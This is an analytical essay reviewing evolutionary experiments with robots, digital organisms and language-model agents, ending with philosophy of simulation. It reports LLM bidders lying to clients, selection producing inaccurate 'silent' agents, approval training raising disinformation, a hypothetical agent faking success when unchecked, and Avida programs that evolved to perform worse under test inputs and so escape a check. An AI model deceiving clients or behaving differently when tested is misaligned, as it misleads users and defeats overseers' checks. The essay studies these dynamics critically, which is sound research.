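Honest signals took two forms. In 12 of the 20 populations of clones selected by colony, robots lit up near food and moved towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food signal worked better, with an average score of 260 versus 197, but no population switched from one form to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that switched on its own would have misled its colony. All 20 populations evolved under identical rules, so this is another case of history limiting what selection can reach.

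The two mixed treatments show that either high relatedness or colony-level selection was enough for honest signals to evolve. Poison signals were much more common when both were present. Robots that detected poison then lit up 82 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent among clones selected individually and 24 percent among unrelated robots selected by colony. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony were the worst foragers of the four treatments, presumably because poor foragers in good colonies also reproduced.

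Misleading signals evolved only when robots were unrelated and selected individually, but under those conditions they evolved in all 20 populations. The robots emitted blue light when they were far from the food. Yet in 17 of the 20 populations, robots still moved towards blue light, and the colonies foraged worse than those without lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved before the misleading signals. Early robots flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Following the light was useful until robots evolved to flash elsewhere.

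### Hiding the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation with unrelated robots selected individually. The robots in one set of 20 populations had to flash at random throughout, while in another set flashing could evolve. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect prediction).

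The robots that flashed at random soon revealed where the food was by gathering around it, and others evolved to approach the light. In the second set, the same thing happened at first, and the information carried by the lights peaked at 0.12 at generation 16. Robots then evolved to flash less, especially near the food. From generation 22 onwards, their lights carried less information than those of the robots that had to flash at random.

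But the information that the light carried about the food never fell to zero in 500 generations. As the light became less useful, robots responded to it less. A robot that flashed near food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection against flashing weakened. Mutation kept producing robots that flashed near food, and eventually mutation and selection balanced. Cutting the mutation rate to a hundredth reduced flashing near food from 12 to 8 percent, but the information stayed about the same because more robots found the food, which offset the drop in flashing.

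The resulting population was mixed. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. Inspecting only a handful of robots could therefore give the wrong impression of the rest. How often robots signal can also mislead. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found that related robots produced reliable signals and unrelated ones did not, but that signalling frequency was a poor guide to reliability.

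### Whether a robot with 30 connections can deceive

These robots have no beliefs about food or each other and cannot intend to mislead. Biologists nevertheless call a signal deceptive if it works by exploiting a response that usually benefits the receiver. By this definition, a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds, regardless of the fly's mental state. *After 150 years of watching* therefore calls the 2007 robots' behaviour "functionally deceptive". Boudry accepts that deception in this sense can evolve without intention.

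The functional definition of deception fits the 2007 result better than the 2009 one. A robot that stays dark at the food withholds information, which is different from sending others the wrong way. In the 2009 experiment, the light still carried a little information about the food, and the robots were still slightly attracted to it. Mitri and colleagues mostly write that robots "conceal" or "suppress" information, which is a weaker claim than National Geographic's headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*.

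An experiment can distinguish the two. A researcher could disable the ability to see blue in some robots from an evolved population and compare how fast they and the others find the food. The lights mislead if the robots that cannot see blue do better, and still help on balance if those robots do worse. The 2007 colonies foraged poorly, which is evidence that their lights misled, although they evolved separately from the colonies without lights and may have differed from them in other ways.

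"Deception" is therefore an acceptable word for the 2007 robots' behaviour if it describes only the effect of a signal and doesn't imply the abilities of a human liar. *After 150 years of watching* proposes comparing deceivers by how complex their behaviour is and how far it depends on one context. The robots' deception is simple and tied to one context, since it involves one light and one kind of arena. An agent that reports false success only when it expects nobody to phone the customer would be a much more complex and flexible deceiver, and these experiments provide no evidence about how easily selection produces such behaviour.

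### Worlds without a score

In all the Lausanne experiments, the researchers calculated a score and bred from the robots or colonies that did well. These experiments are therefore breeder scenarios, even when the outcome was one that no breeder would want. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), a team led from Harvard's Kempner Institute, used no score. They filled grid worlds with agents that have to collect water, energy and biomass to stay alive. An agent that has collected enough can copy itself, with small random changes to its neural network. Agents die of thirst, hunger, attack or old age. *NoiseWorld*, a simulation of signalling robots described in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, also had no score, but the new worlds are far larger, with over 60,000 agents that each have a network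 of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters.

In one experiment, agents started on a beach and in the sea beside it. Those that wandered inland died of thirst and left their biomass there, so food ran short in the water and piled up on land. Agents evolved to walk inland, eat and return in 17 of 20 runs with a compass, but in only one of 20 without. The three failures with a compass were all in the two smallest worlds. In a larger set of runs, populations in the smaller of two worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger one. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) quotes the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that a larger population has more time to recover from an early accident. A behaviour that fails to evolve in a small simulation may therefore still evolve in a larger one.

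Another experiment comes closer to the predictions about AI. Agents in an ocean world could attack, killing every agent in the nine cells in front of them and releasing whatever the victims carried. In a world of 512 by 512 cells, agents with vision attacked in 1.5 percent of their actions and killed about 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 4.5 percent and about 0.38 for agents without vision. Bejjani and colleagues interpret the sighted agents' accuracy as specialised predation, but they warn that blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, in some cases because the agents had crowded together.

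An agent that picked at random among its nine possible actions would attack 11 percent of the time. Competition with nobody in charge produced far fewer attacks than that in both groups, and more accurate attacks where agents could see. This only partly fits the idea that selection breeds aggression. The kill rates also don't measure how much of the killers' food came from their victims. The researchers had supplied the attack and its rewards, much as Ray's instruction set had made parasites possible in Tierra.

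The study did not measure altruism or deception, and it did not set how closely neighbours were related. A new agent appears directly behind its parent, so relatives probably often live close together, and the parent's attack misses its newborn because it reaches only forwards. Agents also inherit a colour that others can see, so they could in principle evolve to spare agents of their own colour, a green-beard effect. A researcher could test this by recolouring agents and counting which ones are killed. Killing that depended on colour would be the first sign in these worlds of the kin altruism that Waibel and colleagues bred for.

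### Who counts as a member of the colony

In experiments that controlled relatedness, selfish or misleading behaviour evolved when unrelated individuals competed within a group and reproduced according to their own scores. This supports Hendrycks's claim that altruism needs special conditions, but an AI developer can create those conditions. A company could give all ten agents in a team the same prompt and copy the prompts of the teams that perform best. That would resemble the treatment in which Floreano's robots signalled most honestly. If the company instead mixed different prompts in each team and copied those of the agents that closed the most cases, it would resemble the treatment that produced misleading lights. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes a similar point about design, that a swarm serves its user's objective better when each robot's interest matches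 the group's.

The robots in these experiments were honest only with members of their own colony, and they never met anyone else. Goings's programs did affect outsiders, because their altruistic act was to kill them. A company's customers are not copies of its agents, so Hamilton's rule does not predict that the agents will be honest with them. If ten identical agents backed up one another's false reports to a customer, they would be helping their relatives, and selection by team score would favour them as long as the score counted those reports as successes.

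## Language-model agents under selection

The earlier examples used an invented company that copies the prompts of its most successful agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues built a small working version in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Their agents all run on the same commercial language model and differ only in their system prompts. A script replaces agents that run out of money with new ones, whose prompts are rewritten from those of profitable agents. The prompts are in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved.

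### A market for arithmetic

Each run has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents get the same problem, for example (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and each submits an answer. They all use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. Their starting prompts are variations on a plain instruction that describes the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic service.

An agent begins with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fines it 500 units for a wrong answer. The other doesn't fine mistakes but charges 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) the agent writes. The script removes any agent whose balance falls below zero. It then picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gives the result to a new agent.

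Under these rules, an agent in the market where errors cost money breaks even if it is right 80 percent of the time, and three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a new agent. In the market where tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. At the start, agents solved 37 percent of the problems and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market.

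Nobody told the agents how the market worked or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. Because no agent could scheme to survive, scheming cannot explain any behaviour that spread.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral control without money ten times. In the control, the script removed two random agents each round and picked the parents of their replacements at random from the whole population.

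| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Every run in the market that fined errors ended with higher accuracy and longer answers than any run in the market that charged for tokens. The prompts show how this happened. Late prompts contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud" in the market with fines, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the market with token charges.

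### Why a charge for tokens reduced accuracy

The token market paid the same for right and wrong answers, so nothing in its rules favoured inaccuracy. Accuracy fell because it is linked to answer length. Biologists call such features correlated traits, which change together under selection because they share a cause.

The cause here is that a language model usually fails to multiply two five-digit numbers correctly unless it writes out the intermediate steps. A prompt that asks for those steps makes the agent more accurate but also more costly to run, and a prompt that forbids them has the opposite effect. Agents that cost less to run survived longer in the token market and were more often among the five most profitable, so the script copied their prompts, and the new agents also skipped the steps and were inaccurate. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy had a negative covariance with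 fitness.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was almost as strong in the neutral control (0.78) as in the two markets (0.82 and 0.81), so selection did not create it. An experimenter could have measured it beforehand and predicted the collapse.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew about this link. The choice makes the demonstration clear, but the experiment doesn't show how often selection for one trait will bring along another that nobody expected. They also mention two other possible cases from research on training. Models trained to write insecure code became harmful in unrelated ways, and models trained to win human approval became more flattering and less accurate.

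The correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy leaves about a third of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Part of that is luck, since many agents answered only a few problems, but some prompts may have produced more correct answers per token than others. The token market gave those prompts no advantage. A market that also fined errors might have selected and spread them. Pilgrim and colleagues propose mixed markets as a next step, and accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where somebody verifies the work.

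The paper compares the silent agents to the selfish ones that Hendrycks predicted. They fit his definition, because the silent prompts spread at the expense of anyone who needed the right answer. But these agents did not attack or exploit one another, and anything they hid could be worked out with a pocket calculator. This was also what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, since people wrote the payment rules and a script controlled reproduction. The closest parallel is the potatoes that became poisonous while farmers were breeding them for other traits.

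### Separating selection from mutation bias

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points when agents were fined for errors. It also rose by 29 points in the neutral control, where accurate agents had no advantage, which suggests that selection did not cause all of the increase under fines.

The likely reason is mutation bias. When a language model rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add detail, and an agent with a more detailed prompt may write out more of its working. Other researchers have studied repeated rewriting on its own. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a story passing through a chain of 50 agents. The story changed in bursts, and between them the agents copied it unaltered. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tests whether such chains have an attractor, a point that the text approaches wherever it starts. It measures the attractor's position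 and the strength of its pull, from 0 to 1. A pull like this on rewritten prompts would be a mutation bias.

Subtracting the change in the control from the change in each market gives a first estimate of what selection did.

| Market | Trait | Total change | Change in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | Accuracy (points) | +57 | +29 | +28 |
| Errors fined | Tokens per answer | +131 | +73 | +58 |
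| Tokens charged | Accuracy (points) | −27 | +29 | −56 |
| Tokens charged | Tokens per answer | −149 | +73 | −222 |

About half of the rise in accuracy under fines may therefore not be due to selection. In the token market, selection worked against a tendency towards longer and better answers, so the fall of 27 points is only about half of selection's effect.

Pilgrim and colleagues compared the final rounds and found significant differences from the control in three of the four cases. The exception was the longer answers under fines (p = 0.21), which mutation bias and chance could explain without selection.

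The rise in accuracy in the control was not significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117, compared with 0.039 before correction). This is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because a test with ten runs can easily miss a moderate effect. The reported test statistic also implies that accuracy fell in at most two of the ten control runs, whereas drift would have lowered it about as often as it raised it.

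The problems could also have contributed. The agents faced different problems in the first and last rounds, and if the last ones were easier, accuracy would rise in every condition. That would affect a comparison of the first and last rounds within one condition, but not a comparison of final rounds between conditions, because the experimenters used the same ten sets of problems for all three.

The subtraction may also overcorrect. The script rewrites a prompt only when it replaces an agent. It made 480 replacements in the ten control runs and 485 in the token market, so those counts match well. In the market with fines for errors, it made only 186, because accurate agents seldom went bankrupt. If each rewrite adds the same bias, that bias would account for only about 11 of the 57 points in that market, and selection could account for the other 46. On these rough assumptions, selection caused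 between a half and four-fifths of the rise. A better control would replace agents at the same times as a particular market run, but pick both the agents to remove and the parents at random.

### What the family trees show

Every new agent had one parent, so Pilgrim and colleagues could trace each run's final agents back to its 20 founders. In the control, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end, so chance alone had eliminated about 13 of the 20 lines. In the token market, an average of only 1.3 lines survived. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. The two conditions replaced almost the same number of agents, so differences in turnover cannot explain this result.

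Where errors cost money, 5.1 lines survived, and the largest made up 47 percent of the population, compared with 32 percent in the control. This difference is modest, but it arose from fewer than half as many replacements.

The 20 agents at the end of a run are related by descent and have similar prompts, so counting them as 20 independent results would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore use one average per run in their tests, which gives them ten data points per condition instead of 200.

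When one founder's line takes over a population, everything in its prompt spreads, including phrases that save no tokens. Biologists call this hitchhiking. An observer of a single run might therefore see an odd habit shared by all the agents and conclude that the market had rewarded it, when the agents had only inherited it from the winning founder. Comparing runs with different founders would reveal the mistake.

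The experiment was short by the standards of digital evolution. On average, the script replaced the agent in each place only about 2.4 times in the token market and less than once where it fined errors. Improvements had little time to build on one another, whereas in Avida they did so over thousands of generations. Much of the change may have come from sorting variants already present among the founders.

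The experiment also used a single model, and the experimenters had adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They chose five-digit numbers because accuracy in the pilot was close to 50 percent, so it could rise or fall. A model that could multiply such numbers without written steps would probably not have shown the collapse. Pilgrim and colleagues present their work as an example of one set of sufficient conditions, and it supports that claim well, but it doesn't estimate how often companies would see the same result.

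### Users who copy one another

Researchers use the word "evolution" for several kinds of experiment with language models, which differ in what changes over time. In the arithmetic market, each agent keeps the same prompt throughout and only the make-up of the population changes, which is selection in the strict sense. In other experiments, new agents read advice from their predecessors, or one agent rewrites its own prompt after seeing its results. Behaviour can then change a great deal even if no variant leaves more copies than another.

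*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the February 2026 study in which simulated users copied one another's models and instructions, belongs with the arithmetic market. Each of its 512 users had an AI assistant that ran on one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and had either a "Selfish" or a "Collective" instruction. The models were given the rules and payoffs of the games, but they wrote their strategies as short programs before selection began, so they could not respond to it. Selection could only change how many users had each combination of model and instruction.

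In each generation, a user compares results with a random other user and may copy that user's choice. The probability of copying is 50 percent if both did equally well and never exceeds 73 percent, however large the gap. Mutation occasionally replaces the model or the instruction at random. It is as likely to turn a Selfish user into a Collective one as the reverse, so without selection each instruction would average half the population over many runs. The experimenters know that the mutation bias in the instructions is zero because they wrote the mutation rule. Pilgrim's team had to estimate the bias because a language model did the rewriting.

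The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund that everyone shares. In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

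| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Selfish instructions won in large groups in all three games, and everyone did poorly. This is partly because of the payoffs. In the public goods game, the fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups also did better because of their make-up, according to the study. By chance, some groups of 4 consist entirely of Collective users, who do well together, and others then copy them. Helpful behaviour also spread in the robot experiments when it mainly benefited other helpers.

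A user's instruction is an imperfect guide to how the assistant behaves. When the experimenters made selection four times as strong in the common resource game with groups of 4, the share of Collective users fell from 56 to 12 percent. Counting instructions alone would have suggested that cooperation had collapsed, but welfare rose slightly, from 91 to 94. Gemini's Selfish strategies now made up 87 percent of the population, and in small groups those strategies did not exhaust the resource.

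### Advice from the survivors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used models that are now at least two generations old, but later studies still build on their design. Twelve agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round, a script pairs the agents and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor can give away any part of its holdings, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The agents would all become rich if they all gave generously, but each does better for itself by keeping what it has.

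Partners never meet again, so an agent cannot directly repay a gift. But each donor sees what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Donors can therefore refuse to give to stingy agents. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive and six new agents join them. The game runs for ten generations.

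These agents have far more information than the ones in the arithmetic market. Their instructions explain the game, tell them to end with as many units as possible and state that the best half will survive. The game may also have appeared in the models' training data. Each new agent reads the strategies and scores of all six survivors and reasons about what would succeed before writing its own strategy.

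This is only partly selection. Removing the poorer half changes the population's make-up, as in the arithmetic market. But a new agent has no single parent, and a model produces its strategy by comparing six examples in pursuit of a goal. Generosity could therefore rise because generous agents survived or because new agents arrived at it by reasoning.

Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, while those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little and those based on GPT-4o gave less and less. In the best run of each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o. The pattern was the same when the multiplier was 1.5 or 3 instead of 2.

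Runs of the same model also differed. Cooperation became established in three of the five Claude runs. Those three began with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 percent, and the other two began at 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity to succeed. This is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would have had the three highest starting values one time in ten.

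When donors could also pay to reduce a recipient's holdings, the Claude agents became richer on average, although they used the option in only 0.06 percent of encounters. The Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and became much poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes consider mutation bias as one explanation for the differences between models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Selection could also explain part of the difference, because more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. Without a neutral control, nobody can tell how much mutation bias and selection each contributed. Vallinder and Hughes propose to test for the bias by comparing the strategies new agents write when the background population stays the same.

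*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulates two kinds of agents that change in different ways. The simple rule-based agents copy the numerical settings of more successful agents, with small mutations. The language-model agents instead observe results, propose rules in words and vote on which one the group will adopt. The outcome depends on the model's existing tendencies and the wording of its prompt as well as on the vote.

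### An agent that rewrites its own prompt

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and delivery times. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' claims and was supposed to choose one bidder. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compared the claims with the profiles and counted the falsehoods. In a sample, human experts agreed with 96 percent of the client's decisions, and their judgments of deception closely matched the auditor's.

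After bidding, an agent learns the result, considers why it won or lost, and rewrites its instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models and allowed each agent one revision. The table shows the range across the models when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
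| Turns that contained a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents lied in most sessions before they revised anything. Revision made falsehoods more frequent within a session, by 12 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. "Drift towards deception" therefore fairly describes this change only if it means that agents which already lied began to lie more.

Even these increases are uncertain. The figures before revision are the same as those for single-message bids. In a single-message session, the last two measures in the table should be equal by definition, but for Qwen they are 88 and 52 percent. The two bidders' success rates in those sessions also add up to far less than 100 percent, although the client is instructed to name a winner. The study does not explain either discrepancy.

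The scenarios also put honest bidders at a disadvantage. In the published example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants. The client never finds out whether the winner delivered, and a liar loses no future business.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in evolutionary theory means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot invade once almost everyone uses it. Testing for stability would require a population of deceivers, a few honest newcomers and a record of who leaves more copies. This experiment has no such population. In its "Neutral" condition, agents reflect without advice about honesty but still learn whether they won, so the condition is not a neutral control. A proper control for self-revision would report wins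 and losses at random, which would show how far a model moves towards deception just because someone asks it to improve a sales strategy.

In other conditions, the models received advice on how to revise their strategies, in ten scenarios whose instructions permitted deception. Gemini won every contract when advised to be honest, though it still made false claims in about 40 percent of its turns. Ying and colleagues also tried strategies from one scenario in the nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies developed under advice to deceive, but Qwen won only 67 percent of the time with those developed under advice to be honest. This is some evidence that deceptive sales tactics transfer more easily between jobs, at least when clients cannot check the claims.

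Self-revision may matter as much in practice as selection, and it works faster because one agent can change its behaviour after a single loss. The two call for different safeguards. A company can stop self-revision by preventing agents from editing their prompts, but this would have changed nothing in the arithmetic market, where no agent edited its own prompt.

### Training on an audience's approval

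El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, produced side effects like those in the arithmetic market by training models, without a population of agents. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then adjusted the model's weights to make the preferred version more likely. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

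Selection takes place among the messages, since the experimenters keep one and discard the other. But there is only one model at any time, so it has no competitors that leave fewer copies, and it changes by learning instead.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on five kinds of harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. For example, after training with readers' comments, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the original model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. For Llama, that share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, while its posts also became more popular.

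Simulated readers preferred the trained model's product descriptions to the original model's, and so did people, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

This experiment weakens the case for inferring evolution from bad side effects. Selection among prompts and training on approval can both increase a harmful trait that nobody asked for, because both favour whatever scores well. To find out why a company's agents had become less accurate, investigators would have to check whether the company had retrained its model, let agents rewrite their prompts or copied some prompts more than others.

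### Where the results agree and clash

The results of these experiments depended on the choice of model. Claude and GPT-4o agents moved in opposite directions in the donor game, as did Qwen and Llama when trained on social media posts. Results from one model therefore cannot be taken to hold for language models in general.

The studies differ on cooperation. It grew among Claude agents in the donor game, but Selfish instructions took over in the large groups of the 512-user study. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests populations of 12 agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models' tendency to cooperate persisted under selection. The paper notes an apparent conflict with the 512-user study and leaves open whether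 population size or the copying rule explains it.

The 512-user study had the same number of users throughout, yet its results were much better in groups of 4 than in groups of 64, so population size cannot be the whole explanation. The number of agents that interact at once probably matters more. What agents know about one another may also matter. In a repeated two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a partner who defected, and in the donor game it can refuse to give to a player who gave little. In the 512-user study, assistants saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not single anyone out. An experimenter could test whether this matters by letting players in groups of 64 see who had cooperated, while keeping the models and the copying rule the same.

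Mutation bias may account for some of the disagreement too. In the arithmetic market, rewriting by Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have pushed agents towards more careful work without any reward for it. If rewriting by other models pushes in other directions, two populations under the same selection could end up behaving very differently. Running the donor game with a script that picks the survivors at random would be a good way to test this. In 2024, one run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost Vallinder and Hughes about ten dollars.

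## What an evolved population on a computer is evidence of

An experimenter who has run the arithmetic market ten times knows a lot about ten small populations of agents, but Hendrycks and Müller make predictions about other populations, most of which don't exist yet. Philosophers of science distinguish the object, which is the system a researcher studies, from the target, which is the system the researcher wants to learn about. An experiment has internal validity if it shows what caused its result, and external validity if the result also holds for the target.

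People who work with digital organisms have mostly discussed external validity by arguing over whether to say that a population on a computer really evolves or only simulates evolution. If it only simulates evolution, its results may just follow from what a programmer assumed, but if it really evolves, they look more like observations of nature.

### Simulation or instance

A population of programs in Avida actually meets Lewontin's conditions for selection, whatever the programs are made of, whereas a computer model of a storm doesn't produce any real rain.

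Avida also fits poorly with a narrow definition of computer simulation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote in 1990 that computer simulations explore mathematical models that nobody can solve analytically, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* points out that people also simulate models they can solve. A typical weather model starts from equations for moving air and approximates their solution. Avida's makers had no such equations, so they wrote rules for running and copying programs, then let the programs run.

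Pennock (2007), in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of the real thing and always leaves out another, and that which properties are relevant depends on people's purposes. Whether a system is a simulation of something or another instance of it can therefore depend on the context. He concludes that Avida and Tierra simulate the evolution of living things in one sense and are instances of evolution in another.

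For example, Avida is at most a simulation of the evolution of the eye. It captures the role of intermediate forms that are useful for other purposes, but leaves out light, tissue and growth from an embryo. But it is an instance of evolution by natural selection, because it has everything that Lewontin's definition requires.

Some later descriptions keep only half of this conclusion. *Exploring the Relationship between Experiences with Digital Evolution*, a study of Avida in the classroom, cites Pennock for the claim that Avida is a true instance of evolution rather than a simulation of it. TeachEngineering's *Introduction to Digital Evolution Handout & Tutorial*, written for pupils, describes real evolution in a model environment, which is closer to his view.

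Supporters of the instance view also use an analogy, which appears in the International Society for Artificial Life's *Introduction to digital evolution*. Nobody would call the evolution of plants a simulation of the evolution of animals, because the same process is at work in different material. The New Atlantis' *The Logic of Science* adds that scientists routinely study a process apart from the things that take part in it.

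The analogy is fair, but proving that Avida's programs really evolve doesn't prove that AI agents will evolve as they do. Oaks really evolved too, and a biologist can learn almost nothing from their evolution about whether male lions will kill cubs.

Pennock's question is more useful when asked about each part of an experiment separately. In the Lausanne experiments, the computer really copied the robots' genes, but the wheels and the food were simulated. In the arithmetic market, the agents gave answers that were really wrong, and only the money was simulated. In *Evolving Deception*, the bidders wrote real falsehoods to a fictional client who could never discover them, so a conclusion that depends on how clients react to being cheated would rest on the simulated part.

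### The materiality thesis

Many scientists trust experiments more than simulations, and the philosophers Mary Morgan and Francesco Guala have tried to explain why. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls their shared view the materiality thesis. It amounts to this argument:

1. The object of an experiment consists of the same kind of stuff as its target, while the object of a simulation shares only an abstract form with its target.
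2. Shared material justifies conclusions about the target better than shared form does.
3. So experiments are a better guide to the world than simulations.

Morgan and Guala work on economics, where the thesis is most natural. Morgan writes that "ontological equivalence provides epistemological power". A student who plays a bargaining game in a laboratory is a human being, like the buyers and sellers outside it, while a line of code that represents a buyer is not.

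Two things can share material to different degrees. A sample of uranium is an excellent guide to uranium in general. A mouse is a less close match for a human, and a plastic mouse is a poor match even for a real mouse.

Parke tests the thesis on Lenski's long-running experiment with bacteria, because Lenski's group and their collaborators used the same 12 populations to draw conclusions about very different targets.

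By generation 10,000, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold in three of the populations because of mutator genes, which disable the machinery that corrects copying errors. These bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so a mutator can spread along with a helpful mutation in the same cell. Paul Sniegowski and his colleagues concluded that the same process might explain high mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

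In one population, average cell size stayed the same for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 percent over the next 100, and held steady for another 300 before rising sharply again. Lenski and two colleagues attributed the jumps to rare helpful mutations that each swept through the population. They suggested that such sweeps might also explain cases in the fossil record where long periods of little change end in a burst of change. Their suggestion applies where helpful mutations are rare enough to occur one at a time and the population has used up its existing variation in fitness.

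The conclusion about disease relies on shared material, as Morgan and Guala describe. The bacteria in the flask and the bacteria in the patient belong to the same or closely related species, so they probably have similar repair machinery. The conclusion about fossils applies to any population that meets the stated conditions, whether of snails or of horses, and the reasoning does not depend on what the animals are made of. Shared material therefore does not support every conclusion that experimenters draw, so the first premise of the thesis fails as a general description of experiments.

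A defender of the thesis could answer that the conclusion about fossils is the weaker of the two. Parke does not judge which is better supported, so her example does not rule this out. Her case from chemistry is harder to answer. Chemists know enough about bonds to calculate how swapping one atom for another will change an angle in the backbone of DNA, and making the real molecule would cost far more without answering the question any better.

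Parke also draws on two other critics, Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg. Parker objects that shared material does not always permit a better inference. A bathtub of seawater consists of the same stuff as the Atlantic, but a computer would be a better tool for forecasting the tides. Both critics doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between material and formal similarity. The bacteria illustrate the difficulty. Two strains may share a repair enzyme, which sounds like a material similarity, but the argument about mutation rates depends only on what the enzyme does, which sounds like a formal one.

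These critics can accept that samples of the target are often the best place to start. Parke recommends them wherever background knowledge is limited. For a new combination of drugs, she would trust tests on mice, or better still on human volunteers, over a computer model of the body. But she would give up realism for control when a question concerns evolutionary processes in general. For example, Thomas Keller and colleagues studied which processes make the standard predictions of fitness fail at high mutation rates. They used simulated populations and said that they were not modelling any biological system. With living organisms, they would have struggled even to identify the fittest genotypes.

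Parke's dissertation, *Experiments, Simulations, and Lessons from Experimental Evolution* (2015), proposes that researchers ask whether the object they studied resembles the target in the respects that matter to their question, given what they already know. This would replace asking whether the study was an experiment or a simulation.

### Programs that did worse when tested

Morgan also argues that although a model can surprise the person who built it, only an experiment can confound its researchers, because a model's results can always be traced back to what the modeller put in.

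Parke answers with an incident in Avida. Charles Ofria and his colleagues wanted a population that could not adapt, so they set the software to copy each new mutant into a separate test environment, measure its fitness there and kill the mutant if the mutation had helped. The population kept adapting. Some programs had evolved to perform worse when they received the inputs used in the test environment, so the test did not identify them as improved and they survived.

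This result probably confounded its discoverers as much as any laboratory accident would. But Morgan's point about tracing still holds, because Ofria's team could fully explain the result once they knew that the programs could tell the test inputs from ordinary ones.

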